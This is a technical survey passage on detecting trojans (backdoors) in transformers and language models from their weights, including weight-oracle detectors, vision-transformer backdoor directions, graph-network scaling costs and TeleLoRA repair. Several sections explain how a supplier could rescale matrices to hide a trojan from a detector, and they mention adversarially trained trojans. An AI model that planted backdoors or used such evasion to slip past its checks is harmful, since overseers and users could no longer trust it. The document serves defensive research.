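Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, took a different approach to trojans in transformers by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to answer questions about the weights of much smaller transformers. Each small transformer has one block, two heads, a residual stream of 8 coordinates and 16 feed-forward neurons. It reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and assigns the sequence to one of ten classes. According to the paper, it has about 2,000 weights, not counting the embedding, which the language model doesn't see.

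The researchers split each weight matrix into rows to feed it to the language model. A learned linear layer maps each row to a 2,048-number token embedding, and a learned vector added to the embedding identifies which matrix the row came from. The language model receives these embeddings with a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" and picks a short answer.

The researchers trained the detector on clean models and models with deliberate faults, such as enlarged value and output matrices, added noise, or feed-forward neurons set to zero. They count none of these models as trojaned, so the detector had to apply what it learned from harmless faults to trojans. They generated about 4,400 models during training and asked the detector 17 kinds of question about them. At test time, they asked 13 questions related to anomalies, converted each answer into a number and averaged the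 numbers into a suspicion score.

One of the training faults is very close to a trojan, however. In the "dominant token" models, one token pushes the output towards a particular class wherever it appears in the sequence. Kabra and colleagues call this the closest training example to a trojan, but argue that it lacks targeted behaviour conditional on a trigger. But a token that pushes the output towards a chosen class does most of what a trigger does, so detecting real trojans requires less generalization than the absence of trojans from the training set suggests.

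They tested four types of trojan, each with a single token as the trigger:

- In the standard type, the trigger is the first token, so the attention layer has to carry its effect to the last position.
- In the last-position type, the trigger is already where the model makes its prediction, and its effect can mostly bypass the value and output matrices.
- In the stealth type, the trojan has one fiftieth of the standard weight in training. It typically works 40 to 90 per cent of the time and leaves a fainter trace.
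- In the adversarial type, training also penalises the model whenever the statistics that simple detectors use move away from those of clean models.

The table compares the language model with two simple statistics. The first is the overall size of the weights, and the second combines the size and the singular values of the value and output matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along different directions, so one large value among small ones means a single direction dominates.

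| Trojan type | Overall weight size, AUROC | Value-output statistic, AUROC | Language model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Adversarial | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Last-position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Stealth | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The value-output statistic is slightly better on the standard type and close to guessing on the last-position and stealth types. The language model is never the worst, and its AUROC is at least 0.74 on every type and 0.81 over all four together. This consistency is useful to a defender who doesn't know the type in advance. Kabra and colleagues note that Pitzalis and colleagues independently found a similar weakness in detectors for language-model adaptors, where good results on known attacks did not carry over to unseen ones.

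These figures are very uncertain. The paper describes a test set of 50 clean and 50 trojaned models, which would leave only about 12 trojaned models per type in the mixed test. In a separate test on the standard type alone, the language model averaged 0.93 over five runs and the value-output statistic scored 0.752, well below the 0.927 in the table. At a threshold that caught 94 per cent of these trojans, the language model also flagged 20 per cent of the clean models.

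Kabra and colleagues describe a trojaned model that the detector missed because the trojan had barely changed the weights. Its suspicion score was −56.5, about the same as a typical clean model's −55.5, whereas a trojaned model that the detector caught scored +93.5.

### Learning to simulate the model first

Kabra and colleagues also tried to put into practice the idea behind Dayan and colleagues' proof, in which a network simulates the input model. Before training the detector, they taught the same kind of language model to calculate a small transformer's output from its weights.

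When the language model had to calculate a whole feed-forward layer in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent. The layer adds its result to the residual stream, and a classifier that used only the stream, without the layer's weights, reached 45.1 per cent. The language model was apparently relying on the same shortcut. The researchers then had it perform only single matrix multiplications, five for each run of the small transformer, and left the remaining steps to ordinary code. Together they reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen transformers.

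Starting the detector from this trained simulator lowered its overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.974 on the standard type, but fell from 0.744 to 0.566 on the last-position type and from 0.774 to 0.496 on the stealth type. The ability to carry out a model's calculations was not enough for the detector to identify the suspicious ones. The simulator had also learned to multiply matrices by vectors it was given, whereas finding a trojan requires some idea of which inputs to try.

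### Whether the language model respects weight symmetries

The language model's design doesn't make its answers invariant to weight symmetries. It reads the rows in order, so reordering the 16 feed-forward neurons of a small transformer changes its input, and it has to learn from examples that the order doesn't matter. With 4,400 models from different random starts, and questions mostly about sizes and singular values that don't depend on order, it may have learned this fairly well.

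General-linear changes are a larger problem because they alter the quantities the questions are about. In a clean model, the norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is about 1.6 for the value matrix and 1.7 for the output matrix. In the faulty models with enlarged matrices, these norms reach about 2.5 and 2.7. If a supplier halves a clean model's value matrix and doubles its output matrix, the norms become 0.8 and 3.4. The output matrix then has a larger norm than in any of the enlarged models, although the model behaves exactly as before.

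A supplier could use the same freedom to hide a trojan. Kabra and colleagues found that the detector was about twice as sensitive to small changes in the value matrix for trojaned models as for clean ones, and they suggest that a trojan creates one dominant direction there. But no single matrix was essential to the detector. The largest drop in AUROC, 0.04, came from setting the output matrix to zero. If a head's value matrix has full rank, multiplying it by a suitable invertible matrix makes all its singular values equal and moves the dominant direction to the output matrix. The detector takes both matrices as input and might still detect the trojan, but the paper does not test such a change. Its adversarial trojans avoid detection only through penalties during training.

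The product of the two matrices would be a safer input, since neither change affects it. The embedding might also be worth including. The last-position trojan works mainly through the embedding, the feed-forward layer and the final classifier, and the detector receives only the last two. This may be one reason its score was lowest on that type.

How much the language model contributes is uncertain. A linear classifier on the internal activations of its early layers already had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 at the end. Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller detector on the same faulty models, and they leave open whether one would do as well. A graph network like the one Wolanowsky and colleagues built would be a natural candidate, because it can easily handle transformers this small.

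### A weight score for vision transformers

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied trojans in much larger transformers. They used 12-block ViT-B/16 vision transformers from the public collection BackdoorBench. The models classify images from three standard datasets, with 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training images poisoned.

Most of the paper assumes that the researcher already knows the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues ran each model on images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. This gives one direction in the residual stream that represents the trigger. To test whether the trojan depends on this direction, they removed it from every matrix that writes to the stream, replacing W with W − r rᵀW, where r is the direction scaled to length one. Across 33 models in which the trojan worked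 more than 90 per cent of the time, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent.

This result is encouraging for weight-based detection because it means the trojan usually depends on a specific pattern in the weights. A defender without the trigger cannot calculate the direction, so the researchers looked for a sign of it that they could detect without data.

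Their score starts from the final classifier, whose row of weights c_i is the direction in the residual stream that makes the model predict class i. In a clean model, the first few layers should generally not write strongly in any of these directions, but a trojan might create a shortcut from an early layer to the target class. The detector therefore multiplies c_i by the matrices through which the early layers write to the stream, takes absolute values and adds up the results that exceed a threshold t.

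The last step checks whether one class stands out. The detector subtracts the second-highest class score from the highest and divides by the standard deviation of all scores except the highest, or by t if t is larger. If the top class scores 12, the next one 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the result is 6. A result above 3 counts as a sign of a trojan, and the top class is the suspected target.

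The score worked well on WaNet and on BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. SSBA, whose faint trigger differs from image to image, was often borderline. The score did not work at all on attacks with a visible patch, such as TrojanNN. The pattern was roughly the same for all three datasets and poisoning rates.

Karayalçin and colleagues' study of individual layers suggests a reason. A faint trigger spread across the image changes every patch a little, so the model can detect it in each patch separately, and the information reaches the classification token in earlier layers. To detect a local patch trigger, the model must use position, and the information arrives in later layers. The score examines only early layers, so it would miss the later shortcut. StatNN also had more trouble with an opaque patch than with subtler triggers in the ResNet-18 experiment,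 although it uses all the layers.

The method takes about a minute per model and needs neither images nor a reference population. But its results depend on the threshold and the number of layers, and the researchers report them for a grid of both settings, which a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for clean models, so its results cannot be compared with the AUROCs of the trained detectors.

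### Which symmetries the score respects

The score has no learned parameters, so it is not a weight-space network, but it is invariant to permutations. Reordering the residual stream reorders the entries of c_i and the rows of the writing matrices in the same way, so their products stay the same. Reordering feed-forward neurons or heads only changes the order in which the detector adds the products.

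The score is not invariant to general-linear changes. For example, with a two-coordinate stream, a class row c = (1, 2) and an output matrix whose columns are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the products are 3 and 1, so with a threshold of 2 the class scores 3. If a supplier halves this output matrix and doubles the matching value matrix, the model behaves as before, but the products become 1.5 and 0.5, both below the threshold, and the score drops to zero.

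The same trick fails on the feed-forward layers, which use GELU, but it works on the classifier rows through the learned scales of the normalisation step before them. The defender could fix both weaknesses by multiplying those scales into the classifier rows and replacing the output matrix with the product of the output and value matrices.

Closing these gaps would not stop an attacker who designs the trojan to evade the score. Karayalçin and colleagues say that an attacker with full control over training could bypass it relatively easily, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that any published detector may help attackers design trojans that evade it.

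## Memory, model size and the number of reference models needed

The largest transformers in the experiments above have 86 million parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about eight billion. To check Llama-3.1-8B, a detector that reads every weight would have to handle inputs more than 90 times larger than any tested so far.

### What a graph network costs

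A graph network treats each weight of the input model as an edge and stores a short list of numbers, called features, for each edge. An MLP with L layers of d neurons each has about Ld neurons but Ld² weights, so the edges account for most of the memory and computation. Training a graph network with K layers and w features per edge requires keeping every layer's features until the backward pass computes the gradients. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore estimate that training needs memory of order Ld²Kw. The time is of order Ld²Kw², because each layer multiplies an edge's w features by w × w matrices.

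With 64 features stored as 32-bit numbers, each weight takes up 256 bytes in each layer of the detector. A weight usually takes 2 bytes in the model file, so one layer of edge features is 128 times larger than the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 28 processors with 64 GB each.

A one-layer graph network with 52 features per edge needed 51.8 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB) to train on one vision transformer of 21.7 million parameters. The edge features alone, stored as 16-bit numbers, would take only about 2 GiB. Much of the rest is probably intermediate results, because the network joins each edge's features to those of the neurons at its ends and stores the combined lists for the backward pass. Memory grew in proportion to the size of the input model in these tests. If that continued, training on a model with 7 billion weights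 would take about 18 terabytes.

Hierarchical pooling avoids most of the extra memory that a deeper network needs. Suppose the network applies k₁ layers with w₁ features to the full graph, pools each layer of the input model into one node, and then applies k₂ layers with w₂ features to the small graph. Its memory use is then of order Ld²(k₁ + 1)w₁ + Lk₂w₂. The extra 1 is for the pooling step, which also processes every edge.

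An input model with 24 layers of 1,000 neurons has 24 million weights. A plain graph network needs about 24 layers to carry information from one end of this model to the other, and with 64 features per edge it stores about 36.9 billion numbers. A hierarchical network with one layer on the full graph and 24 on the pooled graph stores about 3.1 billion, a factor of 12 fewer, and the 24 pooled layers account for only 37,000 of them.

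Pooling lets a deep detector use only a little more memory than a shallow one, but the first term still contains d², so memory use remains proportional to the number of weights in the input model.

### The price of general-linear symmetry

The GMT-GL network of Wolanowsky and colleagues is invariant to general-linear changes because its edges carry the products of the attention matrices. For one head, the query and key matrices hold 2 × d × d_k numbers, where d is now the width of the residual stream, and their product holds d². The product is d/(2d_k) times as large, which is 6 times for GPT-2 small, with d = 768 and d_k = 64, and 16 times for a model with d = 4,096 and d_k = 128. When the heads divide the stream's width equally, this ratio is half the number of heads. The same ratio applies to the value and output matrices and their product.

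In GPT-2 small, this turns 28 million attention weights into 170 million edges, which increases the whole graph from 124 million edges to about 266 million. A model of this standard kind with 7 billion weights, 32 blocks and 32 heads would have about 39 billion edges, and one layer of features would take 10 terabytes instead of 1.8.

Most of these entries are redundant. A 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64 has 589,824 entries, but 94,208 independent numbers determine it. A defender could instead rewrite each head's query and key matrices in a standard form of the same size, for example by computing the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the product W_Qᵀ W_K and setting the query matrix to Σ^½Uᵀ and the key matrix to Σ^½Vᵀ. If the singular values are all different, only the signs of the 64 pairs of vectors remain arbitrary. Nobody appears to have tested this in a trojan detector, and nearly equal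 singular values could make the standard form unstable.

GMT-P avoids the extra edges by giving up general-linear invariance. It did about as well as GMT-GL on clean language models, but these models had at most 5.1 million parameters, and nobody had deliberately disguised them. Wolanowsky and colleagues expect much larger models will need specially designed graph-learning methods.

Transformer-NFN is limited by the term described earlier that grows with the cube of the stream's width. The vision transformers with 21.7 million parameters have a stream width of 384, so this term needs 56.6 million coefficients for each pair of input and output channels. With eight input and eight output channels, it needs 3.6 billion coefficients, about 167 times the number of parameters in the inspected model. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues judged the method intractable at this size.

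### Measured limits

To find where each design stops working, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues generated random vision transformers with 6 to 86 million parameters and processed them one at a time on a processor with 64 GB of memory. Each graph network had about 660,000 parameters and one layer at each level.

| Network | Largest model in training | Largest model in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | 22 million | 38 million |
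| Hierarchical, message passing | 29 million | 60 million |
| Hierarchical, row-column layer | at least 86 million | at least 86 million |

The row-column layer replaces message passing on the full graph. It is the four-coefficient layer described earlier, with added terms for the neurons at either end of each weight. It multiplies each edge's features by one matrix, whereas message passing needs at least five such products, and it doesn't store the joined lists. On the transformers with 21.7 million parameters, it cut training memory by 60 to 63 per cent. The three-level version, which pools its graph a second time, needed 13.2 GiB and 563 milliseconds per training step, compared with 51.8 GiB and 776 milliseconds for the plain network's single layer.

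The lighter layer treats all the heads in a block as one matrix, so its column means mix the heads together, which could hide a trojan that changes only one of them. This didn't hurt its accuracy predictions on clean models, which were as good as those of message passing or better.

Prediction needs less memory than training because the network can discard each layer's features after using them. On ResNet-18, a plain graph network used 3.5 GiB for prediction at every depth from two to eight layers, but training ran out of memory with more than three layers. An organisation with enough memory could therefore train a detector that others run on smaller machines.

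Even when a deep plain network fits in memory, it takes longer to train than a hierarchical one. On the small MNIST transformers, a plain network needed eight layers and 8.1 hours of training to match a hierarchical network that took 3.5 hours.

Another way to fit a larger model in memory is to sample its edges. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues describe work by Knyazev and colleagues, who used a graph network to forecast how a model's weights would change during training. The largest model they trained it on had about 1.6 million parameters. They also applied it to a Llama-style model with about 111 million, but had to sample only 5 per cent of its edges, and each prediction still took more than ten seconds.

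Sampling weights is riskier for trojan detection than for forecasting. If the evidence of a trojan is in 20 weights, a random 5 per cent sample misses all of them about 36 per cent of the time. If the evidence is a relation between two particular weights, the sample contains both only about one time in 400.

### Fainter traces in larger models

Memory is one obstacle to analysing the weights of large models. Weight analysis also detects trojans poorly in these models, which Reese and colleagues attribute to trojan signatures becoming statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches for the input that activates the trojan, needs far more compute but was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

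A trojan can be harder to detect in a larger model. Suppose a trojan raises 10,000 weights by half a standard deviation each, and a detector adds up all the weights. In a model with 1 million independent weights, the trojan shifts the sum by five times its standard deviation across clean models, and the AUROC is almost 1. In a model with 100 million, the shift is only half the sum's standard deviation, and the AUROC drops to about 0.64. This calculation assumes that the trojan's total effect on the weights doesn't grow with the model, which may be wrong if the attacker fine-tunes every weight.

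A detector that examines individual neurons can avoid some of this dilution. The hierarchical network pools each layer using the maximum and standard deviation as well as the mean, so one extreme neuron can still stand out in a wide layer.

The decline that Reese and colleagues report can't be put down to model size alone, because other things changed along with it. Between the 2021 and 2024 rounds, for example, the task and the architecture changed, and the number of reference models fell from 1,656 to 12. Weight-based detectors depend on reference models, so the shortage could explain part of the decline.

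Training the detector on small reference models could avoid training large ones. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried this for predicting accuracy, training on vision transformers of up to 48 million parameters and testing on architectures of 60 to 86 million. The table gives the rank correlation τ.

| Predictor | Unseen architectures, up to 48 million | 60 million to 1.5 times the largest training model | All from 60 to 86 million |
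|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.795 | 0.481 | 0.445 |
| Plain graph network | 0.577 | 0.223 | 0.079 |
| Hierarchical network | 0.849 | 0.324 | 0.207 |

All three predictors did much worse on the larger models, and the simplest was best at ranking them. The hierarchical network systematically underestimated their accuracy. The larger models were also more accurate, averaging 83 per cent against 55 per cent in training, which made the test harder than a change of size alone would have. A trojan detector only has to choose between two labels, so it wouldn't have to predict these higher accuracies, but it would still have to recognise signs of a trojan in layers wider than any in its training set.

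### Why reference models get more expensive

Producing N reference models and training the detector on them requires N × (T + E × S) compute, where T is the compute needed to produce one model, E is the number of passes the detector makes through the population, and S is the compute for one detector training step on one model. Both T and S grow with the number of weights, so larger models require more compute per example. Fine-tuning a public model instead of training from scratch reduces T, but it leaves S unchanged if the detector still reads every weight.

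If the detector is the row-column network and its running time grows in proportion to input size, one training step on a model with 7 billion weights would take about three minutes. Training for 100 passes over 1,000 reference models would take about 210 days of processor time, ignoring the memory problem. Storing 1,656 models of this size in 16-bit numbers would take about 23 terabytes.

A detector that needs fewer examples is therefore more useful on large models than on small ones. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested this by predicting the accuracy of clean ResNet-18 models using 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the training checkpoints (560, 2,800 and 5,600). The table shows τ. SANE, which splits the weights into tokens, is the only method in the table that doesn't account for permutation symmetry.

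| Predictor | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.614 | 0.633 |
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Plain graph network | 0.744 | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| Hierarchical, three levels, row-column layer | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Hierarchical, no neuron-level layer | 0.851 | 0.882 | 0.898 |

The plain graph network did better with 560 checkpoints than SANE did with all 5,600, although SANE's encoder had been pre-trained on the full set. This suggests that building in symmetry can greatly reduce the data needed, but the two methods differ in many other ways. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that SANE's developers used about five times as many models.

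The plain and hierarchical networks respect the same symmetry, so the gap between them comes from the rest of the architecture. At 10 per cent, the version without a neuron-level layer beat the plain network by 0.107, so summarising layers and comparing the summaries was enough to produce a gain. In another test, the networks had to combine layer-level and block-level values into a proxy for how strongly a model can amplify changes in its input. A three-level network matched the plain one with a fifth of the training data.

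The advantage depends on the task. When predicting performance on corrupted images from 10 per cent of the data, StatNN had the highest τ, 0.847, against 0.808 for the plain graph network and 0.783 to 0.839 for the hierarchical versions. With very few reference models, a defender may do best with layer statistics.

Even 560 checkpoints is far more than the 12 reference models in the 2024 round. The closest evidence for such small numbers is Huster and colleagues' sorting experiment, in which 20 small image classifiers were enough. Those classifiers had started from random weights, whereas large reference models usually share a starting point. Using symmetry therefore probably saves fewer examples for large models, which are the most expensive to train.

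### Reading less than the whole graph

SANE (Schürholt et al., 2024) cuts weight matrices into tokens and trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, on them without labels. A smaller predictor then works from the compressed version. Splitting a model with 7 billion weights into rows of 4,096 gives about 1.7 million tokens. That is too many to compare all at once, but a network can process them in shorter stretches.

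The method discards both the graph and the symmetries, so it has to learn from examples that neuron order doesn't matter, as the language model of Kabra and colleagues does. Relations between weights in different stretches are also harder to learn. The method therefore needs more reference models, which offsets part of the memory saving.

Probing methods do not use the weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cite two of them. Kahana and colleagues represent a model by its responses to a set of learned inputs, and Horwitz and colleagues probe a single layer. The query-based trojan detector of Xu and colleagues also relies on responses to learned inputs. It needs a few runs of the suspect model, so anyone able to use the model can apply it.

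Probing a whole model is also invariant to every symmetry that leaves its function unchanged, including those that Wolanowsky and colleagues left out of their group. But the probes have to be close enough to the trigger to affect the model's output, which is much harder to achieve for a large language model than for a small image classifier. Probing a single layer avoids running the whole model, but the layer's outputs come in the arbitrary order of its neurons, so the detector again has to account for permutation symmetry.

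The detector's input can be much smaller when a supplier distributes a LoRA adaptor separately from its base model. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix consists of 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Updates of this size to the four attention matrices in each of 32 blocks total about 17 million numbers, which graph networks can handle. The two thin matrices of an adaptor also have a general-linear symmetry, and Wolanowsky and colleagues cite work by Putterman and colleagues on networks that respect it. A detector that reads only the adaptor would miss any trojan in the base model.

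### TeleLoRA

*TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) is the permutation-symmetric method that has run on the largest language models, but it takes activations as input instead of weights. It trains a network to generate LoRA adaptors that make trojaned models ignore their triggers, and doesn't classify models as clean or trojaned.

For each linear layer, the network takes a matrix X of N activations, which are the length-H input vectors the layer receives while the language model processes N sample texts. It outputs two thin matrices, U and V, and the layer then computes W(I + VᵀU)x + b instead of Wx + b. About 50 activations were often enough. For H = 4,096, 50 activations contain 204,800 numbers per layer, 82 times fewer than a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix.

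Reordering the layer's input coordinates reorders the columns of U and V in the same way, and the order of the sample texts doesn't matter. As with the equivariant layers described earlier, the number of learned coefficients doesn't depend on the input's size, so one network can be applied to language models of different widths.

Lin and colleagues also show how symmetry reduces the number of coefficients and operations that more complicated functions need. A general second-order polynomial in N inputs has N² + N + 1 coefficients, or 2,551 for N = 50. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, four are enough. The sum of all pairwise products equals the square of the inputs' sum, so computing it takes about N operations instead of N².

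Training still has to involve the language models themselves, and the researchers divided it into three steps to save memory:

1. The network generates the adaptors for one language model, one layer at a time.
2. The language model runs with these adaptors, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each adaptor.
3. The network processes each layer again and uses that gradient to update its own coefficients.

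The generator and the language model never need memory for their backward passes at the same time. One generator also serves all layers of the same type, such as all query matrices. Sharing the generators and processing layers separately cut memory use by a factor of 25 to 100. The researchers could train on several language models of up to 8 billion parameters with 24 GB of memory on a single processor.

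The method was tested in a TrojAI round that supplied two language models for training, one clean and one trojaned, and withheld 21 for testing. Six public models were added to the two supplied for training, and 1,000 examples were generated for each of the eight. Each example paired a manipulated question with a clean answer. The manipulation was a known trigger where one was available and otherwise a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

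The round's fidelity score is the share of the attack's success that a repair removes, multiplied by the share of general accuracy that it keeps. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 45 per cent and accuracy from 60 to 54 per cent scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. TeleLoRA scored 0.51, an ordinary LoRA adaptor trained on the same examples scored 0.45, and the method of another team in the programme scored 0.52.

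So a permutation-symmetric network can work with language models of this size, but the result provides little evidence about detection. Only one of the eight training models contained a trojan, so the network may have learned a general resistance to suspicious text instead of a way to recognise trojans. It also treats each layer separately, whereas Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suspect that trojans leave traces in the relations between distant layers. Its inputs come from running the model on sample texts, and if those texts lack the trigger, a trojan may barely affect the inputs. Lin and colleagues describe how the same kind of network could detect trojans from weight matrices, activations or confusion matrices (tables of which classes a model mistakes for which). Using weight matrices would again require computing resources that grow with the number of weights.
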